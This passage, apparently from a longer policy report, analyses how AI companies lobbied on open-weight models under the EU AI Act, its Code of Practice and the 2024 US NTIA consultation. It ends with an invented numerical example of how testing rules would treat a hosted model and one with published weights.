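The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, set out what computation providers must count. They are not binding on companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers count the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the computation used for evaluations or failed experiments. The European Commission (2025) also excludes the computation used to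 train the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. A small open model distilled from a large closed one can therefore stay under the threshold, which may suit companies such as Google that publish small models related to the ones they sell.

Above the threshold, providers of openly licensed models have the same duties as other providers. They owe all four basic duties and must also assess and mitigate systemic risks for as long as the model is in use, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Recital 104 says only that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse a provider from these duties. A stronger argument is that a provider who cannot withdraw a model after release has more need to test it beforehand.

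These duties apply equally to open and closed models but burden open developers more, because a developer of open weights has to do most of the work before release. The Act also gave the Commission power, from 2 August 2026, to order a provider to recall a model from the market and to fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An open developer could respond to a recall order only by taking down its own download page.

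### From a broad exemption to a narrow one

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that runs a platform for sharing code, had argued for an exemption more than a year before the deal. Its position paper *EU AI Act* (2022), published that October, asked legislators to exempt "the sharing of free and open source software code and AI models" as a research activity. It also asked them to delete the words that brought open-source software into the Council's definition of general-purpose systems, and to establish that platforms hosting code are not "distributors" with duties of their own.

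The last request protected GitHub's own business, but the first two would have helped anyone who published a model. GitHub accepted that the law should apply when someone put an open model to a high-risk use, even if they didn't charge for it. It also wanted to avoid a "perverse incentive" for companies to open-source a system simply to escape regulation. Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, was then trying to keep high-risk duties from applying to all general-purpose systems, whether open or closed. If Microsoft had wanted to suppress open models, it would have had little reason to let its subsidiary make these requests, although GitHub depends on open developers in a way that the rest of Microsoft does not.

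The Parliament's position of June 2023 granted part of the request. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* quotes the provision, Article 2(5e), in full. That provision exempted openly licensed AI components from the Act unless a provider marketed them as part of a high-risk system or one of a few other regulated kinds. Under its final sentence, the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models". A volunteer who published a language model would therefore have the duties in Article 28b, though one who published a training tool would be exempt.

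GitHub tried to change this with EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models. In their joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, they counted several hundred open models that met the Parliament's definition of a foundation model. They asked for the Act to state that collaborating on open components and placing them in public repositories created no duties, and for requirements on foundation models that took account of open-source development.

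The coalition argued that openness helps outsiders find faults. It cited Lensa, an app that sexualised women when it turned users' photographs into illustrations. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an open image model trained on a LAION dataset, and a reporter was able to search that dataset and identify images that encouraged the behaviour. The example supports publishing training data more than publishing weights, and the exemption that legislators eventually passed requires developers to publish weights but not training data. The coalition also conceded that openness was not enough by itself and that AI needed regulation.

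Stability AI, which had objected to the Parliament's uniform treatment of models, proposed amendments that would have applied Article 28b to an open model only if somebody used it, or the developer intended it for use, in a high-risk system. Open models released commercially for other purposes would have had to follow only the Act's general principles, such as transparency and human oversight. Stability contrasted a researcher who shares a fine-tuned model with a "sophisticated corporate actor" that releases a powerful base model. Stability released base models itself, so the Act would probably still have covered at least some of its releases under this wording. The amendments would also have required every high-risk system to use a compliant model, so hospitals and employers might have been unable to use an exempt developer's work.

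The call to cover powerful open models came from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), an international safety group that works on catastrophic risks. It sent negotiators its recommendations in October 2023. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) proposed that the provider of a frontier model should comply "regardless of whether it is provided under free and open source licenses". Bas argued that evaluations matter more for open models because the developer has less power to intervene after an incident. Under the proposal, open models below the frontier could be exempt, to allow research on them and large collaborations to continue.

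Bas suggested 10^24 operations as a starting threshold and counted seven existing models above it. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would also have qualified as frontier. The paper also said that providers of frontier models should "keep control over their models along the entire value chain", which nobody can do after publishing the weights. Bas's draft legal text was milder, requiring control and monitoring only when a provider offered the model as a service, such as through an API. If adopted, the general recommendation would have prevented open releases at the frontier, whereas the draft text would have placed the control and monitoring duty only on closed labs.

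Mistral's supporters opposed the duties on foundation models themselves. Without those duties, an exemption would have been largely unnecessary. The December deal gave them less than they wanted, but any Mistral model below the threshold could still qualify for the exemption if its licence was open and the company's paid services did not count as monetisation.

The final arrangement most resembles the RCG proposal. It gives relief to ordinary open models but not to the most powerful ones, and its threshold is ten times higher than Bas suggested. GitHub and its partners did not get open models excluded from the Act, but the result was better for them than the Parliament's text, which gave foundation models no relief. The resemblance doesn't show that RCG persuaded anyone. Negotiators had been discussing tiers for months, and some relief below a threshold was an obvious compromise between the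 two sides.

### Company requests on the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a set of voluntary measures that providers can follow to show they comply. Independent experts drafted it in stages during 2024 and 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the draft's transparency chapter exempted open models that met the conditions of Article 53(2), its copyright chapter applied to all models, and its safety and security measures applied only to models with systemic risk.

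The safety and security part also used the phrase "fully open source model" without defining it. The German internet-industry association eco asked whether the phrase would cover a model whose licence ruled out certain uses. The answer mattered to developers who publish weights but forbid, say, military applications.

Several companies' comments on the Code are public because Germany's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to ministries and members of parliament. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six papers on the Code registered by Google's German subsidiary. Google sent one, a single page in German called *AI Act Code of Practice*, to members of the Bundestag on 17 February 2025. In it, Google complained that the drafts went beyond the Act and EU copyright law, required outside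 risk assessments at every stage of development, and would force companies to reveal trade secrets. It asked for a fundamental revision and did not mention open models.

Microsoft made similar complaints in two papers to the German economics ministry, neither of which discusses open models. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, sent in February, it objected to compulsory reports every six months and to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, sent in April, it asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional, drop the reporting of near misses and remove harmful manipulation from the list of systemic risks that providers must assess.

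Nearly all of these requests would have eased the filer's own obligations, and some would have helped only closed labs. For example, Microsoft didn't want to document how a model's architecture departed from standard practice, but an open developer has to publish its architecture anyway to qualify for the exemption.

Microsoft's requests on monitoring, by contrast, favoured open-weight developers. Under the drafts of the Code, providers of systemic-risk models were expected to monitor how people used them after release. Microsoft argued in February that it should be enough to receive reports from the businesses using a model, investigate them and act where appropriate. In April it asked the drafters not to mandate particular monitoring techniques. Open-weight developers can run a reporting channel, but they cannot inspect private use of their models. If Microsoft had wanted the Code to favour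 hosted models, it would have had reason to defend compulsory monitoring, but it asked for the requirement to be weakened. It cited customers' privacy and overlap with other parts of the Act, so the benefit to open-weight developers was probably incidental.

### Microsoft's paper on the guidelines

The Commission consulted on its guidelines between 22 April and 22 May 2025. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a three-page paper in the German lobby register, made the most specific requests about open models. The paper carries no company name, but the register lists it under Microsoft Deutschland GmbH and records that the company sent it to the economics ministry on 23 June (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Part of the paper answers a question from the consultation,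 so Microsoft may have given the Commission much the same text.

Microsoft asked the Commission to raise the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, preferably before the model rules took effect on 2 August 2025. It argued that the existing threshold would capture models less capable than those the law was meant to cover. The table shows how the change would have affected the 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which used 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

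| How the developer offers the model | Duties with the threshold at 10^25 | Duties with the threshold at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, through an API | Four basic duties and the systemic-risk duties | Four basic duties |
| Weights published under an open-source licence | Four basic duties and the systemic-risk duties | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Weights published under a licence that fails the Act's test | Four basic duties and the systemic-risk duties | Four basic duties |

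Every developer of such a model would have gained, but those releasing under an open-source licence would have gained most because they would also have regained the exemption. People who worry about powerful open models would count this against the proposal. Microsoft's request would have helped its open competitors, and also Microsoft itself if it or OpenAI had models in this range.

The paper's treatment of fine-tuning also favoured people who build on downloaded models. The consultation draft could have given a modified model systemic-risk status if the original and the modification together used more than 10^25 operations. If a start-up downloaded the smaller example model, which used 9 × 10^24 operations, and used another 1.5 × 10^24 to adapt it, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, and the start-up might have owed the heaviest duties in the Act. Microsoft asked the Commission to remove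 this rule, warning that it could also discourage small safety improvements to models near the threshold.

BSA (2025), the software trade group that Microsoft founded, went further and rejected compute as the main test. It called the Commission's figure "in essence, an arbitrary threshold" and wanted a test based on a model's core capabilities. BSA argued, for example, that a company that adjusts a model to filter email should not face the same duties as one that builds a large model for the public. Microsoft was willing to accept compute as an imperfect interim measure, with a capability test as an optional alternative. BSA did not address the open-source exemption in its announcement of its position.

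Microsoft wanted a narrow definition of monetisation that would leave more developers exempt. It proposed counting only revenue that the original provider earned from uses outside the open-source licence. Paid hosting, fine-tuning and adaptation would not count if the licence allowed them. This would have protected the business models of companies such as Mistral and of Microsoft itself, which publishes the Phi models and sells cloud services on which customers can run them.

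### The ruling against Llama's licence

Microsoft's last request about open models would have narrowed the exemption. It asked the Commission to confirm that MIT, Apache and other licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source, meet the Act's test. It also asked the Commission to say that "restrictive licenses (e.g., Llama 4, RAIL)" do not.

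Llama 4's licence lets most people use and change the model freely, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission from Meta. That clause affects almost no one except Meta's largest competitors, probably including Microsoft. Bloom, a model built collaboratively, has a Responsible AI License (RAIL), one of a family of licences that forbid certain harmful uses.

Under the ruling, Meta would have lost the exemption for its smaller Llama models. It would have had to write technical documentation, inform downstream businesses and appoint a European representative, as Microsoft has to do for a closed model. These requirements are modest for a company of Meta's size, which could also have avoided them by changing its licence. A research collaboration that used a RAIL licence to discourage misuse would have found the paperwork harder. Google might also have been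 affected, because it moved its Gemma models to the Apache licence only in 2026. The ruling would not have affected models above the threshold, which lose the exemption anyway.

Microsoft's request has a sound legal basis. The Act's exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute a model, and a licence that denies permission to some users because of their size arguably does not meet that requirement. Microsoft's wording named a competitor, but it applied a definition that many open developers already followed and would have left every model under an Apache or MIT licence exempt. It therefore suggests rivalry with Meta more than hostility to open weights.

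Microsoft did not ask the Commission to abolish the exemption in any of these papers, nor did Google in its one-page paper. OpenAI did not mention open source in its 2022 white paper. But a handful of short papers can't establish what the companies said elsewhere. Google's six registered papers on the Code include one of 102 pages, and Microsoft had registered eight on the Act by March 2026, according to the 2026 version of its Lobbyregister entry. The short papers also don't show Anthropic's view of the exemption.

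### What the Commission adopted

Microsoft got part of what it wanted in the July guidelines. The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25, although it noted that it had the power to change the figure. It dropped the sum that had worried Microsoft from the section on modified models. Under the adopted test, somebody who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as many operations as the original's training. The start-up in the example would fall below its limit of 3 × 10^24 operations, so it would have no obligations as a provider. Anyone who exceeds the limit has to document only the modification, unless the original model carried systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties also apply.

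The European Commission settled on a monetisation rule that is workable for open developers. A developer may sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version as long as the model remains free to obtain and use. The developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, if the model doesn't work without a paid service, or if people can get the model only from the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the data is used only for the model's security.

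The Commission listed "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" among the terms that disqualify a licence, giving the example of a requirement for additional licensing above a certain number of monthly users. It did not name Llama, but Llama 4's clause fits that description. Licences restricted to research or non-commercial use are also disqualified.

The Commission's guidelines treat RAIL licences more favourably than Microsoft had proposed. They first say that a licence should allow use without restrictions other than attribution and sharing on similar terms. But they later permit safety-oriented terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. Some RAIL licences could meet these conditions. The Commission also allows developers to verify users before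 a download without losing the exemption.

These results cannot show how much Microsoft's paper mattered. The Commission also consulted its own experts and the member states, and the licence ruling follows fairly directly from the wording of the Act. Microsoft had asked for a change in the law on the threshold, but did not get one by the date it wanted.

The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that by the end of July, OpenAI and Google had said they would sign the finished Code and Meta had refused. Google repeated its concerns about copyright, trade secrets and slow approvals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025). Providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission warned that it might ask them for more information and more access to their models.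 Developers covered by the open-source exemption needed only the Code's copyright chapter. Meta's Llama 4 licence had just failed the Commission's test for that exemption, so Meta would also have to show that it met the documentation duties.

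## Comments to the 2024 US consultation on open model weights

Open models were a side issue in most papers the closed labs sent to European officials. The US government asked about open models directly in early 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each sent a signed answer dated 27 March.

### The questions and the number of answers

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to report on their risks, benefits and suitable rules. The order's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that work in many contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. NTIA ran the consultation for the department.

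The notice in the Federal Register (2024) contained nine questions, most of them in several parts, that gave companies an opportunity to ask for restrictions. NTIA asked how long open models take to match closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of published weights, and whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards. It also asked whether some people should have no access to open models, and whether the order's cutoff of 10^26 training operations was a useful way to identify risky ones.

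Google's Gemma models, which then had 2 and 7 billion parameters, were below the minimum size in the order's definition of a dual-use model. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 met the minimum, and NTIA also treated Mistral's Mixtral as a dual-use model. A restriction based on the definition would therefore have applied to two of Google's open competitors but not to Gemma.

NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the number at 362. Neither organisation explains the difference, though duplicates or late submissions could account for it. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), cites a response that the federal cybersecurity agency sent in May, well after the deadline.

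### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

Much of the debate was about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. NTIA listed seventeen commenters who supported this approach, including Microsoft, Meta, GitHub and several civil-society groups. OpenAI and Google are not on the list, but both used the idea. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) advised against basing policy on the danger that criminals might use a language model as a search engine, since they have had search engines for decades.

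People who agreed to judge open models by their marginal risk could still disagree about what to compare them with. Suppose that an open and a closed model can both find flaws in software, and that the closed lab blocks nine out of ten malicious requests. Both models add the same capability compared with a search engine. But compared with the closed model with its filters on, the open model also answers the nine requests that the lab blocks. Its marginal risk then rises whenever the closed lab improves its filters, even though the open model hasn't changed. The added risk is small compared with older open-weight models that do the job nearly as well. Closed labs therefore had reason to stress their safeguards, and open developers to stress web searches and the tricks that defeat those safeguards.

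As an example of what hosting allows, OpenAI (2024) described its recent work with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. This is good evidence that publication removes a means of intervention, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because OpenAI did not say how much the models had helped the hackers or what they turned to after losing access.

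### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI began its comment with the history of its own releases. In 2019 it had worried that people might use GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, to produce phishing emails. It released small versions first, looked for misuse, and published the full weights when it found no significant harm. In 2020 it offered the much more capable GPT-3 only through an API. It quoted its explanation from the time, that revenue would help pay for its research and policy work and that an API would make it easier to respond to misuse.

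OpenAI then praised both methods without committing itself to anything, saying that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both" open weights and hosted products. It said open weights had helped academics study how models work inside, let people run models on their own devices, and allowed creative modifications. It also mentioned its own open releases, CLIP and Whisper.

OpenAI's main proposal was that developers of models costing "on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more" should assess whether those models could cause a catastrophe. If the risk was high, they should put "appropriate mitigations" in place before release. This would apply whether or not they planned to publish the weights. OpenAI thought developers of cheaper models should not be expected to do such assessments, because the evidence suggested a much lower risk and the cost could discourage small developers.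 A $2 million assessment, for example, would add less than 1% to the cost of a $300 million model but 40% to that of a $5 million one.

The proposed threshold was high for its time. NTIA cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train, so OpenAI's own model might have fallen below it. NTIA also cited research showing that the training costs of leading models were doubling about every ten months. At that rate, a model trained twenty months after GPT-4 would cost about $400 million. The proposal would therefore have applied mainly to the next generation of models, including OpenAI's. Among open developers, Meta was the most likely to reach the threshold, since it planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024.

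A lab that wanted to burden open developers in general would have chosen a lower threshold. The proposal would also have become more lenient as training grew cheaper. NTIA observed that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. A developer who reached a dangerous capability cheaply could have escaped assessment under OpenAI's threshold. This is a weakness in a safety measure, but it would also be an odd feature in a proposal meant to suppress competitors.

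OpenAI added that the developer of an open model should test what a malicious person could turn it into, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI already did some of this testing on its own models. It also argued that advanced capabilities would eventually spread, including to "countries of concern", and that governments should prepare. (A year later, it asked for action against Chinese models.) It suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, improving the detection of disease outbreaks, and giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models so they could strengthen their defences. It said a developer that found severe risks might have to warn infrastructure operators or limit API access before a wide release, much as security researchers withhold news of a software flaw until the maker has had time to fix it.

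| OpenAI's request | Class | Effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both open weights and hosted products | Support for openness | None by itself |
| Assess catastrophic risk in the most expensive models and mitigate it if high | Neutral rule with unequal burden | Small unless a model is rated high, then severe |
| Expect no such assessment of cheaper models | Support for openness, with some relief for the filer | Spares nearly all of them |
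| Test what malicious fine-tuning could achieve | Neutral rule with unequal burden | More testing, and a harder test to pass |
| Invest in society's resilience to misuse | Support for openness | Makes later releases safer, largely at public expense |
| Keep government evaluation voluntary | Relief for the filer | Gives them the same relief |

None of these is a direct restriction. OpenAI did not say whether the law should require the assessments, and it praised the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing models. Ten months earlier Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but OpenAI did not request licences in its comment.

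### OpenAI's internal rule as a general standard

The comment also described a stricter rule that OpenAI had adopted for itself. Its Preparedness Framework rates each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, autonomous operation, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model rated High or Critical unless mitigations brought the risk down to Medium or below, and not to train a Critical model at all. It is unclear whether an open-weight release could have met this rule if a government had made it binding on everyone.

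A model rated Medium or lower could have been released with open weights if its developer showed that malicious fine-tuning did not raise the rating to High. In 2025, OpenAI did essentially this with gpt-oss and judged that the fine-tuned versions fell short of High.

Suppose a model is rated High because it could guide a novice through much of the work of making a biological weapon. A company that hosts the model can filter questions about pathogens, watch for suspicious accounts and offer some features only to vetted laboratories. It then tests the model again with those safeguards running, and if the rating falls to Medium, it can start selling access. A developer who plans to publish the weights can train the model to refuse such questions, but OpenAI advised testing open models after malicious fine-tuning. NTIA cited researchers who had stripped the safety training from a version of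 Llama 2 for less than $200, and refusals that can be removed so cheaply would hardly lower the rating.

The open developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, by filtering the training data or making the model "unlearn" it afterwards. Microsoft (2024) told NTIA about research on unlearning and on "self-destructing" models, which are meant to be difficult to retrain for harmful purposes. Both were still research projects in 2024, and nobody had shown that they would withstand a determined attacker. The other option was to wait for society's defences to improve. OpenAI said that safely releasing a severely risky open model might depend on this. But a developer cannot make a whole country screen its DNA orders, and OpenAI did not explain whether defences built by others would count towards the rating.

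The rule would thus have barred nearly any open release of a model rated High, while a closed lab could still have sold a model with the same abilities. This is the best evidence in the comment for the suspicion that safety standards designed by closed labs favour those labs.

Several facts weaken it. The rule holds every developer to the same level of remaining risk, and open developers do worse because people really can remove the safeguards from open models. The rule could also delay OpenAI's own products. OpenAI presented it as company policy and did not ask the government to impose it. OpenAI also told NTIA that the difference had "limited consequences" for the moment because even its most capable models were not especially risky.

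The fairness of such a rule would depend on who defined High and how. If a closed lab set the level too low, it could continue selling models of moderate risk that its open rivals could not publish. A rule based only on capabilities could also block an open model whose marginal risk was slight because it was no more dangerous than one already in circulation. OpenAI wanted government to help develop the science of evaluation, which would have given outsiders some say over the definitions.

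### Google's presumption and trial period

Google went further towards restriction than OpenAI. It believed that the benefits of many open models still outweighed their risks, but that future models with strong skills in areas such as manipulation, deception, cyberattack or self-replication should face a "strong presumption against making their weights openly available". Google wanted AI labs and outside experts to consult governments on thresholds of risk beyond which developers should not share weights. If a government enforced such a threshold, it would directly restrict the most capable open models.

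Google also said guidelines could suggest that developers offer their most capable models through an API or something similar "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents" before publishing the weights. Google did not say how long this period should last or whether the guidelines should be binding.

A company that already sells hosted access could comply easily. A university consortium would have to build or rent a service, pay people to monitor it and hold back finished weights. Meta could afford to do this, but hospitals and banks that wanted to run its model privately would have to wait. Stability AI had estimated a gap of about eight months between a leading closed model and its open rival. If the trial lasted six months, that gap would grow to about fourteen months for those customers, giving the closed lab more time to sell to them without open competition.

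A trial period could make a release somewhat safer by revealing misuse that the developer had not foreseen. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages for the same reason. But an API trial is poor evidence of what people will do once they can remove the safeguards, which is the danger specific to open weights. Adversarial fine-tuning tests that danger more directly, and Google had used it on Gemma before release.

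In a footnote, Google urged the Commerce Department to be "cautious about imposing restrictions" until government, industry and civil society had agreed on more precise definitions. It warned that rules based on limited factors such as computing power could sacrifice the benefits of openness. Google was therefore asking NTIA to prepare for a restriction but not impose one yet.

Some of Google's other requests would help developers of open models. It wanted liability to fall on whoever is closest to a product's end use, especially when the model is open, because the original developer cannot control what people do with it. It had made much the same argument to the European Commission in 2022. Under this approach, if a clinic's software supplier built a faulty tool on Gemma or Llama, the supplier would usually be liable instead of Google or Meta, which developed the models. Google also asked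 for public funding for research on open models and for the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power. It was already contributing to the programme's pilot.

It is harder to see the presumption against release as a sacrifice by Google, which published small models and kept Gemini closed. Neither the presumption nor the trial period would have required it to change what it was doing. Meta, its main open competitor, published its best models and would have had to change its practice once they became capable enough, which could have hurt it a great deal. Google may still have been sincere, since it applied a stricter standard to Gemma than to its closed models and said so.

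### Microsoft's exception for weapons

Microsoft's comment was the most favourable to open models, with one important exception. Microsoft asked for voluntary guidance until international standards were ready, risk assessments that considered marginal risk, and consultation with open-source communities before officials made policy. It wrote that regulating open-source development directly was "difficult and likely to hamper open research and innovation". It preferred to ban harmful uses, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, and to regulate high-risk uses whatever model they relied on. These requests also continued Microsoft's effort in Europe to shift duties from model makers to model users.

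Microsoft made an exception for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that the harm might be so great that it no longer mattered how widely a model was distributed. Capabilities defined by an agency such as the Department of Energy could then trigger export restrictions or "licensing of the model or the environment running it".

The requirement to license the environment would formally apply to both open and closed models. A cloud company could obtain a licence for its data centres, but the publisher of a model cannot ensure that everyone who downloads it has a licensed computer. The requirement would therefore end open publication of the models it covered and send their users to licensed hosts, probably including Microsoft. In effect, it would be a direct but narrow restriction. Microsoft raised it as something that "could" happen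 and left public agencies to define dangerous capabilities. Near the end of the comment, it also said that evaluators might one day find a model risky enough to create an urgent need to limit the distribution of its weights.

Microsoft also tried to protect some open models from export controls. US export rules generally exempt published material, but only if people can distribute it without limits. Microsoft feared that models under OpenRAIL licences might not count as published and could fall under future controls, so it asked NTIA to work with the export-control office to prevent this. In 2025 it asked the European Commission to rule that RAIL licences did not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The second request would have denied an exemption to developers whom the first would have protected, but the two positions are compatible, because a licence can be too restrictive to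 count as open source without justifying export controls.

### Anthropic, open developers and trade groups

It is unclear whether Anthropic filed a comment. The Open Source Initiative's list of notable responses does not include Anthropic, but it also omits OpenAI, which certainly filed one. NTIA cited no comment by Anthropic in its discussion of public safety, but it cited only a fraction of the submissions there. Even if Anthropic filed no comment, that would not show what it wanted the government to do.

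Open developers also accepted some oversight. According to the Open Source Initiative, Meta wanted common, science-based standards for risk assessments and evaluations, and argued that the broad availability of American open models served the national interest. Hugging Face also supported standards for best practice, and wanted safety-by-design requirements to take priority in both development and deployment. OpenAI's call for risk assessments was close to both positions, but it disagreed with them about what should happen to a model that did badly.

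Databricks, a data company that had published an open model, wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level" and to regulate consumer-facing and high-risk uses instead, with most obligations falling on the deployer. Google agreed that most obligations should fall on deployers but disagreed about allowing open weights at the frontier. GitHub told NTIA, which quotes the passage in its notes, that the available evidence on marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. As in Europe, GitHub defended open developers more firmly than its parent company, Microsoft, did.

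According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it had a financial interest in the outcome too. Its warning applies better to Google's trial period than to OpenAI's proposal to exempt every model below a very high cost.

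Trade groups backed by closed labs did not ask for restrictions. BSA, which Microsoft founded, advised NTIA to avoid restricting open models and to consider specific policies only as understanding of the marginal risk improved. MLCommons, which develops tests for AI systems and whose supporters include Google, asked NTIA to preserve developers' ability to publish weights. Its safety working group includes both open and closed developers. Such groups have to satisfy members with conflicting interests, so their comments reflect what the members could agree to and are weak evidence of what any one member preferred.

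### NTIA's verdict and what became of it

In its report, published on 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its fact sheet limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", so the government could still treat future models differently.

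To illustrate the risks of open weights, NTIA quoted OpenAI's account of the state-backed hackers. It also cited the Transformative Futures Institute, which favoured access through APIs, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which reported that Chinese labs had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models of similar quality. Another comment it cited, from the child-protection group Thorn, described how people used open models to make images of child sexual abuse. To illustrate the benefits, NTIA quoted Google and Hugging Face on how open models help researchers find and reduce bias, and a computer industry association on how much easier they are to test. It used comments from Microsoft, Meta and GitHub to support the marginal-risk approach.

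NTIA proposed monitoring in three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. In a hypothetical example, officials track how much training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how hard it would be to get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build it using a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a specialised doctorate, the example calls for restricting only the materials. The model restrictions in this example cover access to closed labs' models as well as open weights.

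NTIA also wanted the government to encourage independent or official audits of certain closed models and, where it had the authority, to require them. Open models tend to match closed ones after a delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", so it regarded the best closed models as an early warning of what open ones would soon be able to do. None of the three labs had requested audits. OpenAI had praised a voluntary approach, and Microsoft had asked for voluntary frameworks.

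NTIA's advice otherwise resembled what the companies had asked for. None of the three had sought an immediate restriction, and all had allowed for tougher measures against future models. The agency kept licences and limits on publication as options but said they would need significant evidence of risk, a more demanding condition than Google's presumption. It didn't adopt a cost threshold. Instead it listed ten factors for identifying powerful models, from training data to performance on particular tasks, and warned that any single number might become outdated. Most open developers and civil-society groups had also opposed restrictions for the time being, so the closed labs deserve little credit or blame for the result.

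President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the report appeared. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration said that the government should encourage open-source and open-weight models and that developers should decide whether to release them. The plan assigned NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt such models.

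## Licences and safety tests before release

The 2024 US consultation was specifically about open models. Most of the closed labs' proposals for licences and safety tests covered any sufficiently powerful model, however its developer released it. A licensing rule requires a developer to get an authority's permission before training or releasing a model. A testing rule requires the model to be tested first, and sometimes to pass. Either kind of rule can treat all developers alike in its wording, yet let one company sell access to a model while stopping another from publishing the weights of an identical one.

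### Two developers and one limit

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that gives criminals too much help with cyberattacks. Examiners pose as criminals and try 1,000 times to get working help with an attack. A developer may release the model only if 50 or fewer attempts succeed. Two developers have trained identical models. One, the host, plans to sell access through an API, and the other, the publisher, plans to release the weights. All the figures here are invented.

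Without safeguards, the model helps in 600 of the 1,000 attempts. After both developers train it to refuse such requests, the examiners succeed 150 times by wording their prompts cleverly, and neither developer can release it yet.

The host then puts a filter in front of the model, blocking 120 of the 150 attempts. It also watches for suspicious accounts and closes them in time to stop half of the remaining 30. That leaves 15 successes, so the host can start selling.

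The publisher can include the same filter with its download, but a criminal can run the model without it. The criminal can also fine-tune the refusals away, which brings the count back to about 600. The publisher could instead remove material about attacks from the training data and retrain the model. This would be expensive and make the model less useful to network defenders. Even if retraining reduced the count to 200, the publisher could not release the model.

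The outcome depends on what the law requires examiners to measure. The table shows the results for the model before any retraining, assuming that the host doesn't let customers fine-tune it.

| What the examiners measure | Host's score | Publisher's score | Who can release at a limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with all safeguards removed | 600 | 600 | Neither |
| The product as supplied, attacked only with prompts | 15 | 150 | The host |
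| The product after any change a criminal could make to it | 15 | 600 | The host |
| The increase over an open model already in circulation, which scores 560 | 0 | 40 | Both |

The last row applies the marginal-risk test. An official's choice among these four measures would determine whether the publisher could compete at all, though the official might think of it as a technical decision.

A law can also require particular safeguards instead of setting a limit. Suppose the publisher finds a lasting way to remove the dangerous knowledge, and the examiners succeed only 20 times even after fine-tuning. Its model would then pass under any of the four measures. But the publisher would still fail if the law required every developer to monitor how people used a model, or to be able to withdraw it. Such a rule is harder to defend on safety grounds, because it would keep out a model the examiners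 had found safe.

### Whether the unequal burden is fair

The best defence of a numerical limit is that the two products in the example differ in danger. A criminal gets help from the hosted model in 15 out of 1,000 attempts and from the published one in 600. If the law set a looser limit for the publisher because the publisher cannot enforce a filter, it would allow 585 more successes per 1,000 attempts.

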